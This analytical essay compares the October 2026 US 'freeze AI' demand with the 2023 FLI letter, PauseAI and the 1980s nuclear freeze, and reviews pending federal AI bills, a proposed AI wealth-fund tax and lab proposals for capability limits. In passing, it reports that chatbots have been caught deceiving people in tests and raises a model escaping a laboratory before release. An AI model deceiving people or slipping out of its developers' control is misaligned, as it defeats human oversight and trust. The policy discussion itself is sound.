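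These students might still have a good reason to support a freeze, because it could give them leverage. Companies that want to resume development would have to accept rules on jobs or a tax on their profits, but only if sharing the gains is a condition for lifting the freeze. Most accounts of the demand leave that condition out. The pressure might also be weaker than it seems, because a company that already leads the market could be comfortable selling its current models while the law kept rivals from overtaking it.

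### The nuclear freeze as a model

Irreplaceable gives its supporters a simplified history of the nuclear freeze: experts called it naive, a million people then filled Central Park, and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". Lovely, who appeared with Aroneanu at the September event and published his article on the nuclear freeze two days later, traces the campaign to Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT. In 1980 she published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which proposed a halt by both sides that covered nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them.

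Forsberg chose these terms because she had noticed that most people avoided campaigns against single weapons, which involved technical arguments and asked one side to act alone. A complete halt by both countries was easy to explain and did not require trusting the Soviet Union to follow a good example. She predicted "overwhelming popular support" for it.

The campaign first went to voters in 1980, when Randy Kehler, who had resisted the draft during the Vietnam War, and other local activists put a freeze proposal on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59% of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Similar proposals then went before about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. Labour unions, retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities and people who simply wanted a balanced budget joined the campaign.

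Reagan's own officials helped the nuclear freeze movement. One said that the United States could recover from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years and that everyone would survive "if there are enough shovels to go around". He meant to reassure people but alarmed them instead. The September 2026 warnings helped Irreplaceable in a similar way, although Coxon and Gao meant to alarm people.

Historians disagree about what the campaign achieved. Henry Maar, whose history of the movement Lovely draws on, credits it with opening up a debate that men with technical degrees had long dominated, and regards religious groups as its most important supporters. Lawrence Wittner gives popular pressure much of the credit for Reagan's turn towards arms control. The timing is some evidence for this, since Reagan told anti-nuclear protesters in a radio address in April 1982 that he was with them. Other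 historians give more weight to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons and to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

The United States and the Soviet Union never adopted a nuclear freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for one in May 1983, but the Senate rejected it that autumn. New American missiles arrived in Europe that November, when relations with Moscow were about as bad as at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, lost 49 states to Reagan in 1984. In 1987 the two countries signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles, and the United States carried out its last nuclear test in 1992. The movement probably changed what politicians thought they could say and sign, but people who marched in 1982 waited years for results, which is little comfort to AI campaigners who expect dangerous systems within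 a few years.

The walkout drew two dozen people outside OpenAI, far fewer than the million who gathered in Central Park for the nuclear freeze. But it took place only two months after Irreplaceable's launch, while the Central Park rally came two years after Forsberg's call. Kehler's 1980 campaign in three districts is a fairer comparison. Even by then, the nuclear campaign had won a vote in places that supported its opponent, whereas most of Irreplaceable's partners belong to the American left. None of them is a church, although Irreplaceable hopes to recruit faith leaders in 2027. Conservative allies may be available. Steve Bannon was due to speak at the same Washington conference on AI as Sanders in September, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI.

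The analogy is weakest on the point Forsberg considered essential. She asked two rivals to stop together, while the Boston organisers asked for a national freeze, the kind of one-sided measure she thought voters would reject. Irreplaceable could fix this by adding China to the demand, but it would then need an international agreement as well as an act of Congress, and its plan contains no step for getting such an agreement.

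A nuclear freeze would also have required very little of ordinary Americans. They didn't use nuclear weapons in their daily lives, and a freeze would have saved taxpayers money, which is how the campaign won over people worried about the budget. Opponents of an AI freeze will be able to point to things that voters would lose. Many voters use AI every day, some hope that it will find treatments for their illnesses, and others hold shares in AI companies through their pensions.

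Nuclear warheads and frontier AI models are also funded differently. The American government bought every warhead in its arsenal, so Congress could have halted production by refusing to fund it. Private investors and customers pay for frontier models, so to freeze their development, Congress would have to forbid companies to spend their own money on it.

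## Could the freeze conditions be met? Congress, public say and shared gains

Congress can ban companies from training a model, even with their own money, but it needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The Congress elected in 2024 ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. As of early December 2026, none of the bills discussed here had become law. Their sponsors can introduce them again, and their texts show how legislators might define safety, public oversight and shared benefits.

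### What would count as regulation

The October organisers asked for guardrails, or a plan for safety, without setting a minimum, but some of their allies had already set one. On 16 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate's leaders from a coalition that included FLI and Public Citizen, one of Irreplaceable's partners. The signatories said a federal framework should at minimum set binding safety standards for advanced AI, require independent audits of every advanced model, and leave states free to pass stricter laws. They did not ask for a pause, and freeze campaigners might well want more. But by the signatories' standard, Congress could not meet the organisers' condition just by making companies publish safety plans they had written themselves.

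### A pause that ends with a new department

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only one of the bills on frontier models that would stop development first and regulate afterwards. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 23 September, four weeks before the walkout. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), it would pause work on AI systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval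 before public release.

The threshold is the one PauseAI uses, and by 2026 it was well below the frontier. A chip of the kind that AI companies bought in large numbers from 2023 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in training it manages perhaps 40% of that. Reaching the threshold would therefore take

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

or about 7 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which many companies outside the leading handful can afford. A hospital's program for reading X-rays would still be far too small to count. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and he hoped that the technology would lead to medical breakthroughs.

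The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another regulator that Congress built largely from scratch, gives a rough idea of how long the pause might last. Congress created it in July 2010, it opened a year later, and it issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, two and a half years after the law. If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill in July 2027 and the new department kept to the same pace, the pause would end in January 2030, which is also Irreplaceable's target date for binding rules.

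A president could change that a good deal. One who wanted American companies back in the race could fill the posts quickly and issue minimal rules, while one who neglected the department would prolong the pause, since the department must be "fully staffed" and few agencies ever fill every post. The companies would have an unusual interest in helping their new regulator get started. They could sue to have the rules struck down, but winning could restart the pause.

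The permanent ban covers superintelligence, which Stan describes as a system that could outthink people in most domains, or that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or take away its power. An earlier summary from Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar by including any system that could match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The best models on sale in late 2026 arguably do that already, so under the earlier wording the department might have had to supervise the destruction of products that millions of people use. The later wording is less likely to cover existing models, but it still doesn't specify who would judge whether a system can outthink people in most domains.

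Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Researchers have caught several generations of chatbots deceiving people in tests, so a strict regulator could use the deception clause to keep nearly any general-purpose model off the market after the pause formally ended.

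Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. In their summary, the sponsors compare this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also say companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means being dissolved.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people "shouldn’t be playing such games", according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had signed the coalition letter a week earlier, praised the sponsors but preferred something "more measured". Others told Casar that a domestic pause should wait for an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to seek one with the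 State Department, but the domestic pause would not depend on reaching one. Trump told the United Nations the same week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### Testing and approval without a pause

By 4 December there were three other serious bills on frontier models, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none includes a pause that begins when the law takes effect.

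The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and the least demanding. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have set duties by the size of the developer, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents, and created uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revised version lets states go further. It has no binding federal safety standards, so it fails the coalition letter's main test. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

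Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Like Trahan, Schiff would have independent organisations do the testing. MONITOR seems closer to what the coalition wanted, since a regulator can hardly grant or refuse a licence without some standard of its own. But it applies only at release, which is too late if a model escapes from the laboratory before then.

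The draft SAFE AI Act deals with that gap. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside the AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and companies would face civil penalties for violations. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders.

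The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, make companies set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The office could also limit inputs such as computing power and require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the office could in effect ban fully automated AI research. In principle, it could slow capability growth almost to a stop. It would first need a way to measure capability, and an administration willing to use the power.

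| Bill | Would development stop at once? | What the government could stop later | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, from 10²⁵ operations | Any advanced system without a charter or approval; superintelligence for good | Introduced 23 September; long odds |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No | Models the regulator finds dangerous | No Republican formally on the new version |
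| MONITOR Act | No | Any release without approval | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | No, except by emergency order | Internal use, release and fast growth in capability | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in July 2027, those parts would begin in January 2029, around when the next president takes office. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but until the evaluators started work, someone else would have to notice the danger.

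If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act or MONITOR, it would arguably meet the protesters' condition on regulation before any freeze had begun. That would be a good result for people who want the freeze mainly as pressure on Congress. But for people worried about the next model, a freeze would be most useful during the 18 months before the rules apply, and of the four bills only the Sanders–Casar bill would cover such a period.

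### The Congress that meets in January 2027

By 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The midterm elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Beyer, his fellow Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Nathaniel Moran were launching the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first in Congress to focus on safety and security risks from advanced AI.

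A caucus, a group of members who share an interest, can't pass or delay a bill, but it can help sponsors find support in the other party. Whitesides said the debate in Washington too often offered a choice between doing nothing and banning AI altogether, and called this "a false choice". That suggests the caucus will be more useful to the SAFE AI Act, which Beyer also sponsors, than to a freeze.

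Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint committee on AI, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. That committee had sole charge of nuclear bills, so it could act quickly and its members learned the subject well. It also firmly promoted nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A joint committee on AI might likewise come to promote the industry it oversees.

Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that it was uncertain whether a legal mechanism existed for a federal pause on the whole industry. That seems right under current law, but Congress could create such a mechanism. It has wide power over interstate commerce, and in 1946 it made the government the only lawful owner of material for nuclear weapons. Companies would probably still sue, perhaps arguing that training a model is speech or that the government must compensate them for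 their losses from a pause.

Politics looks like the bigger obstacle. Democrats will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and far more of them to override a veto by Trump, who remains president until January 2029. He has called attempts to limit AI a "globalist scheme". Yet his administration already controls some releases of frontier models, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would put its current practice into law. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Trump might therefore sign a law on testing and approval, particularly as part of a bill he needs for other reasons, such as the annual defence bill, but he seems much less likely to sign a pause.

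Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, doubts that Congress will do even that much, because technology executives help write the laws and pay for political campaigns. "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. But in a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. Guardrails could include many measures short of a halt, so the poll does not show that 91% would accept one.

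### Who gets to decide

Whether people have "a say" is harder to establish than whether a law on testing is in force. Irreplaceable wants ordinary Americans to decide how and where AI gets used. People could have a say through elections, citizens' assemblies, collective bargaining or local consent, but each of these settles different questions.

The most familiar way to give the public a say is through elections, since voters choose the representatives who pass laws about AI and can later replace them. Sanders told CNN that AI had been a major campaign issue all over the country in the 2026 midterms. But a voter who dislikes a candidate's position on AI may still vote for her because of taxes or abortion, and the United States has no national referendum that would let people vote on AI separately. If an election followed by an act of Congress is enough, any statute that meets the condition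 on regulation also meets the one on public say, and the public gains nothing it didn't have before the walkout. The protesters' complaint about unelected technology leaders suggests that many of them would accept this, but Irreplaceable's wording suggests it wants more.

A citizens' assembly, which the London marchers wanted to be binding, could answer a question about AI alone, such as whether the country should permit superintelligence or which uses of AI in schools are acceptable. None of the four frontier bills would set one up. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make federal laws, so an American assembly could probably only advise, but Congress could commit itself to an up-or-down vote on the assembly's recommendations within a fixed time. Congress went further in a 1990 law on closing military bases. Independent commissions drew up lists of bases to close, and once the president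 had approved a list, it took effect unless Congress voted it down.

The size of an assembly also matters. If organisers draw 150 members at random from a population that is evenly divided, the share on either side will vary by about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.08

or 8 percentage points in either direction, in 95 out of 100 draws. A vote of 54% to 46% might therefore have gone the other way with different members. Organisers can reduce this by matching the group to the population, or by requiring a two-thirds majority. One would know the condition was met when the assembly had reported and the government had acted on the result, including a result that the campaigners disliked.

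Collective bargaining would come closest to addressing the worries of Ryan Dolinsky and other students at the walkout, because it deals with AI at work. American law requires employers with unionized staff to negotiate over pay, hours and working conditions. These employers can often make basic business decisions alone, but they must then bargain over the effects on staff. In 2023, after a 148-day strike, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from making writers use AI and from using AI-written text to reduce their credit. The contract binds the studios but has no effect on what OpenAI trains. About one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and about one in seventeen in the private sector, so most people whose jobs AI affects have nobody to bargain for them, and graduates who have yet to find a job have even less say.

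Congress could widen this route by giving all employees a right to consultation. In Germany, employees can elect a works council whether or not they belong to a union. The council must agree before an employer introduces technology that monitors staff, and since 2021 it can call in an AI expert at the employer's expense. A similar statute would give the condition a clear test. Without one, campaigners would have to decide how many contracts are enough to meet it.

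Residents can also have a say over the buildings. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced on 25 March, is the only one of these bills whose lifting condition covers regulation, public say and shared gains together. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including work already under way, until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

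- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release
- the gains from AI and robotics benefit workers, with policies to prevent job losses and to share the companies' wealth with the public
- new AI data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
- affected communities can approve or reject each project
- new centres get no subsidies and create union jobs

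The moratorium would end only if one of those laws expressly terminated it. That settles who declares the condition met, which the October demand leaves open. But one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could end the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. The list of conditions would matter mainly as a public standard that voters could hold members to.

Some of the conditions may also be too strict to meet. A data centre that uses any electricity from gas adds at least slightly to climate change. The bill would ban exports of AI chips to any country without comparable laws, including laws to share the gains, and this would probably cut off nearly every customer abroad. Domestic enforcement looks more practical, because half-built data centres are hard to hide and the Energy Secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and refuse later permits to companies that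 broke the rules.

During the moratorium, companies could keep training models in their existing data centres. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given result every year, as in the earlier illustration, the same chips could do the equivalent of eight times as much after three years. The ban on upgrades would constrain companies more slowly, as old chips wore out.

Local consent is probably the easiest form of public say to check, because a council or a county's voters either approve a project or reject it. But "communities that would be affected" could mean the neighbours, everyone who shares a river with the project, or all the customers of the electricity company. Residents would decide where a building goes but would have no influence over whether its computers train a medical model or a superintelligence. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the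 day Sanders introduced it, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

### Half the shares

Reporters mostly left shared gains out of their accounts of the October demand, but Sanders has a detailed bill on the subject. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would levy a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. It would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, which would pay in shares (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*).

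The shares would go into a public fund. A company with 100 million shares could issue another 100 million to the fund, which would cut an investor's 1% stake to 0.5%. Companies such as Google that have both AI and other businesses would have to split them so that the public got a share of the AI business, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

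Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They could block company decisions they thought would hurt the public, perhaps including a decision to train a dangerous model. This would be another form of public say, with more direct influence over the laboratories than a local vote on a data centre, although the public would elect only the politicians who choose the commissioners.

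Newsday (2026) gives Sanders's estimate of the fund as nearly $7 trillion, which implies that the AI businesses together are worth about $14 trillion. If the fund is worth *F*, pays out a share *r* each year and divides the money equally among *N* people, each person gets

*D* = *r* × *F* ÷ *N*

With a payout of 5% and a population of about 342 million, that is

0.05 × $7,000,000,000,000 ÷ 342,000,000 ≈ $1,020

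a year, in line with the sponsor's figure of more than $1,000. At 3%, which is closer to what Norway allows its government to spend from its oil fund, it would be about $610. A family of four would get roughly $4,100 at the higher rate. For a worker who loses a full-time job at the median American wage of about $62,000, the payment would replace less than 2% of it. Alaska, whose oil fund Sanders cites as a precedent, paid each resident $1,000 in 2025 from a fund worth more than $100,000 per resident. The AI fund would start with about $20,500 per American.

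Paying out 5% would also be difficult. Large technology companies usually pay dividends of well under 1% of their market value a year, and several leading AI companies pay none. If dividends brought in 0.5%, the fund could pay each person only about $100 without selling shares. If it sold 5% of its shares every year to make the full payment, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), and the commissioners would lose votes as the stake shrank. The public could have the larger payments or lasting control over the companies, but probably not both unless the companies paid out much more of their profits.

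Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses if they fell in value, and the federal government would not. This is true only in the sense that taxpayers would not have paid for the shares and so would have no investment to lose. The fund would own half of each company, so it would take half of any fall. If share prices halved, the same 5% would come to about $510 a person.

Critics argue that the tax would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad, The Center Square reported. The economic argument applies more to future companies than to existing ones. Suppose investors back a risky start-up only if success would return ten times their stake. If they expect the government to take half the shares of every successful company, they will need a start-up that could return twenty times their stake before the tax, and fewer start-ups offer that. Founders could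 also set up in London or Singapore, or keep their American sales just below $200 million.

Supporters can reply that a tax on existing shares doesn't undo the investments behind them. The data centres are already built and the models already trained, so a one-time levy changes who owns the companies more than what they do. The law professors whose proposal Sanders adopted argue in LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* that the tax would raise money and also make the public an owner with a say inside the companies. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* adds a moral reason, that AI companies trained their models on billions of books, songs, photographs and conversations that other people made. Oil companies in Norway face a 78% tax rate on their profits and still drill there, which shows that a country can tax an industry heavily and keep it. But Norway lets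 them deduct their investment costs, and they can't move the oil.

The reply is strong for companies that are already large but weaker for companies not yet founded, because it depends on investors believing that Congress will take the shares only once. If taking them proves popular, the government may want to do it again. A tax on AI profits would frighten investors less, but it would raise little while some leading laboratories still lose money.

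Sharing the gains in this way could also weaken support for a freeze. The $7 trillion estimate depends on what investors expect AI to earn. A long halt would lower those expectations and reduce everyone's payment, so people who receive $1,000 a year from AI companies would have a reason to vote against it.

Mollenkamp thought the bill unlikely to become law under Republicans, and Trump could veto it even after they lost Congress. Campaigners would still have to say when the gains count as shared. Congress could pass the tax in one year, the companies could hand over the shares the next year, and the first payment could come a year after that. A freeze that lasted until the first payment would then run two years longer than one that ended when the law passed.

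### What the companies offer instead

The leading companies want limits of a different kind. Amodei has said he would be open to a verifiable pause if it were truly global and included China, which he thinks unlikely. Without one, he wants democracies to slow frontier AI development "with strong regulation" and to hold China back with chip export controls. But Anthropic's draft federal law, which Politico published on 16 October, was weaker than this suggests. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market.

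On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". They proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their plan amounts to a series of possible pauses, each lasting until a laboratory shows that its safeguards are adequate. But no laboratory would have to pause until it reached the first limit, whereas the protesters wanted an immediate halt.

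The companies would need a common measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on that text, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely words. Better models have lower scores. Developers calculate the score routinely during training, so they could see when a model was nearing a limit and stop in time, which they can't easily do with an exam that they give to a finished model.

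Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A developer could train a capable model to score badly, just as it could under PauseAI's exam limit. Kaplan also expected a limit on perplexity to push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at guessing the next word. His objections also matter for the SAFE AI Act, because a regulator that limits the growth of capabilities has to measure them.

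Even with a good measure, an agreement among laboratories would not meet the condition on regulation, because a company could leave it without breaking any law. Congress could fix that by writing the limits into law and having the SAFE AI Act's evaluators check them. The other two conditions would remain unmet. Under the terms OpenAI proposed, the laboratories would agree on the limits among themselves, without a vote by the public or by the employees whose work the models take over. Under the same terms, nobody outside the companies would receive a share of the next model's earnings.

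## Where the three calls agree and differ

The reasons behind the three calls overlap a good deal, so treating the October freeze as a demand about money and power and the earlier calls as demands about catastrophe would oversimplify them. The October protesters did want the public to have a vote and a share of the gains, neither of which the AI companies' own proposals of late 2026 would provide.

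The table below uses the March 2023 letter as FLI published it and the 2025 terms from PauseAI. The October organisers had no single agreed text, so the last column combines the slogan and complaints from Irreplaceable, the national demand that Boston 25 News reported, the MIT form *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy*, and the account in KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). "Silent" means the wording leaves the question open.

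| Question | 2023 letter | PauseAI | October 2026 freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must stop? | All AI labs, with governments stepping in if they don't | Developers everywhere, under a treaty | Developers in the United States |
| What must stop? | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training of general AI above any of three limits, unless its safety can be guaranteed | "AI development", undefined |
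| When does it start? | Immediately | Now in individual countries; worldwide once there is a treaty | "Now" |
| How long does it last? | At least six months | Indeterminate | Silent |
| What ends it? | Silent, though labs should use the time to write safety protocols | Knowing how to build the systems safely and keep them under democratic control | A plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits (MIT form), or guardrails from the public and Congress (KQED) |
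| Who checks? | Silent, though the pause should be "verifiable" | An international agency that tracks chips and inspects data centres | Silent |
| Reasons given | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control, decisions by unelected tech leaders | Mainly extinction; also concentrated power, manipulation and inequality | Extinction, lost jobs, climate damage, surveillance, decisions by tech executives |

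PauseAI, which has spent years revising a treaty proposal, is the only one of the three with an answer to every question. The calls are most alike in the last row, where all three include the danger that people lose control of AI and the complaint that a few companies are deciding for everyone else. They differ most on what ends the halt.

### Four invented cases

If a pause on each call's terms had been in force for a year, past the 2023 letter's six-month minimum, could developers resume training?

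If a company proved that its next model was safe and outside experts confirmed the proof, but Congress had passed no rules for AI, the company could probably resume under the 2023 letter. FLI wanted protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and a proof would more than meet that standard. It also wanted new laws, but only "in parallel". A strict reader might object that FLI asked for shared protocols for all labs, and one company's proof may not help the others.

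PauseAI's pause would continue. The proof meets its first condition, "until we know how to build them safely", but not its second, "and keep them under democratic control". An international agency might provide that control without an act of Congress, but a company can't provide it alone. The October freeze would also continue. Under KQED's version of the demand, the public and Congress would still have to set guardrails, and under the MIT version, "public oversight, and shared benefits" would both still be missing.

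Suppose Congress passes strict safety rules and creates a regulator, but leaves all the profits with the companies and their shareholders. The letter's pause would end once developers had protocols that met the rules, because FLI never tied the restart to anyone's income. PauseAI would not object to the companies keeping the profits either, but its phrase "until we know how" would keep the pause in force if nobody knew how to build the systems safely. A law can require a safe model without showing engineers how to make one. Even if they knew how, an American regulator would not by itself provide the international control that PauseAI wants.

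Whether development can resume under the freeze depends on whose wording one uses. It can under KQED's account, since Congress has set its guardrails, but not under the MIT form, because the form includes the words "shared benefits". A student who signed up at MIT and a protester who had read only KQED's version could therefore have attended the same walkout and disagreed about whether its demands had been met.

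The order could also be reversed. Suppose a public fund pays every American a dividend from AI and a citizens' assembly has voted to go ahead, but researchers still can't control a model much stronger than today's. The letter's March wording doesn't rule out a restart, since "at least 6 months" have passed. FLI's April policy paper does, because it called for a pause lasting "until they have protocols in place". The April reading fits the letter as a whole better, so the pause would probably continue.

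PauseAI's position on this case is clear. Da Rui and Fournes oppose building a superintelligence "until or unless we know how" to control it. "Unless" allows for the possibility that nobody will ever learn how, and neither the dividend nor the vote would change their position.

The freeze could end before anyone has solved the problem of AI safety, which may surprise some of its supporters. The MIT form asks for "a plan" for safety, and a government could establish one consisting of tests, emergency shutdown procedures and a research budget. Irreplaceable would still want to prevent AI systems "that pose existential risks to humans and the planet", so a ban on the most dangerous ones would outlast the general freeze. But someone would have to sort dangerous models from harmless ones before training, and researchers don't know how to do that.

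If the United States stops and another country does not, none of the three calls makes that a reason to restart. FLI wanted the pause to include "all key actors", so by its standard the pause would be incomplete, but nothing in the letter lets the labs that did stop resume on that ground. They could restart after a year because, as noted above, the minimum had passed. PauseAI asks individual countries to act now and adds that "we cannot expect" them to hold back for long alone, but this is a prediction and not permission to resume. By 2026 its leaders wanted no unilateral pause at all, so they would regard an American halt as a first step at best. The Boston organisers asked for a "national" freeze, and what happens abroad satisfies none of their conditions for ending it.

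A rival's progress might end an American pause before any of the conditions for lifting it are met. According to Newsweek, opponents already argue that a pause would stunt innovation and make the country less competitive against China. Congress could repeal a freeze for that reason, whatever conditions the protesters had set. Stop the AI Race's conditional pledge avoids this problem, but it may never take effect.

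### Reasons and conditions

Sharing the gains changes the outcome only when Congress has passed safety rules and done nothing about money, and then only under the MIT wording. In the other three cases one could delete "shared benefits" from the demand without affecting the result. (In the case of the proof without a law, the lack of public oversight would keep the freeze in force anyway.)

The usual contrast between the calls is wrong about their reasons but partly right about their conditions for resuming development. FLI named jobs and unelected leaders among its reasons in 2023, but neither was grounds for extending the pause. The October organisers, at least at MIT, required similar complaints to be addressed before development resumes. They also kept the fear of extinction. Irreplaceable lists what it refuses to give up as "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives", and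 its plan for 2029 includes "a hard line against catastrophic risk".

Democratic control is harder to assign to one side. PauseAI, the group most concerned with extinction, has had it as a formal condition for years, and FLI added public consent in 2025. The MIT organisers wanted to bring AI "under public control" and decide "whom it benefits", a wider aim than a veto over superintelligence. But their condition, public oversight, could require less than PauseAI's, since a government agency that reads companies' reports might satisfy it.

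The calls also differ on how much safety is enough. PauseAI asks for knowledge that may take decades to acquire. The October protesters ask for a plan or guardrails, which a determined Congress could produce in a year or two. A company that wanted to resume training soon might prefer the October terms, even with a tax attached, to a narrower demand that it prove its models safe.

### The case for broad demands

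Some campaigners think that a movement concerned only with extinction will stay small. In August, Jackson, Ford and Irwin (2026) pointed out in *Think people hate AI now?* that a majority of people dislike data centres, even though the centres have little material effect on most people. Jobs matter far more to people. Anthropic reportedly planned to tell investors that its potential market, based on all the paid work its models might do, was worth over $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the American economy. Jackson and colleagues call such figures "pie-in-the-sky" and acknowledge that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but they expect the anger at data centres to look like "merely a taster" if it does.

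On this view, a campaign that leaves out jobs ignores its largest source of future supporters. Irreplaceable aims to bring them in before the layoffs come, and says the industry is betting that "our anger stays fragmented" in scattered comments and complaints. Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug made a similar point at the London march in February, telling Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" of the argument over whether to worry about extinction or present harms, and that nobody had to choose.

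The other argument for breadth is about who has the right to decide. A freeze would affect many people outside the AI field, and some of them would lose by it, such as a patient waiting for a drug that AI might help to find. It seems fair that they should have some say in when it ends. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues that slogans won't slow dangerous AI but that a citizens' assembly could, if it represented humanity's diversity and was independent of both the frontier labs and national governments. A vote by such an assembly would give the October organisers a far clearer test for ending a freeze than "public oversight". But because governments would have no part in the assembly, they would have no duty to obey it.

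A democratic reason for a pause doesn't require a long list of conditions, though. The July march in San Francisco made a single demand of the heads of the labs. In *stop ai march*, Sloan supported it even if the danger turned out to be less than existential, seeing it as a chance for people to prove that they can make choices about powerful technology. If they can't, Sloan writes, the market already runs the planet as "a machine god".

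The nuclear freeze also weakens the argument about numbers, because a very broad coalition supported its very narrow demand. According to Lovely, the historian Henry Maar calls the National Conference of Catholic Bishops the campaign's "moral backbone", and the bishops didn't need a religious condition in the text. An AI campaign could perhaps recruit nurses and coders in the same way.

The comparison with the nuclear freeze movement has limits, because nuclear war threatened nearly everyone in the same way, while AI may put a translator out of work and make a shareholder rich. A halt that ends as soon as the models are safe would give the translator only a delay, so she has more reason to care about its exact terms than a bishop who supported the nuclear freeze in 1982.

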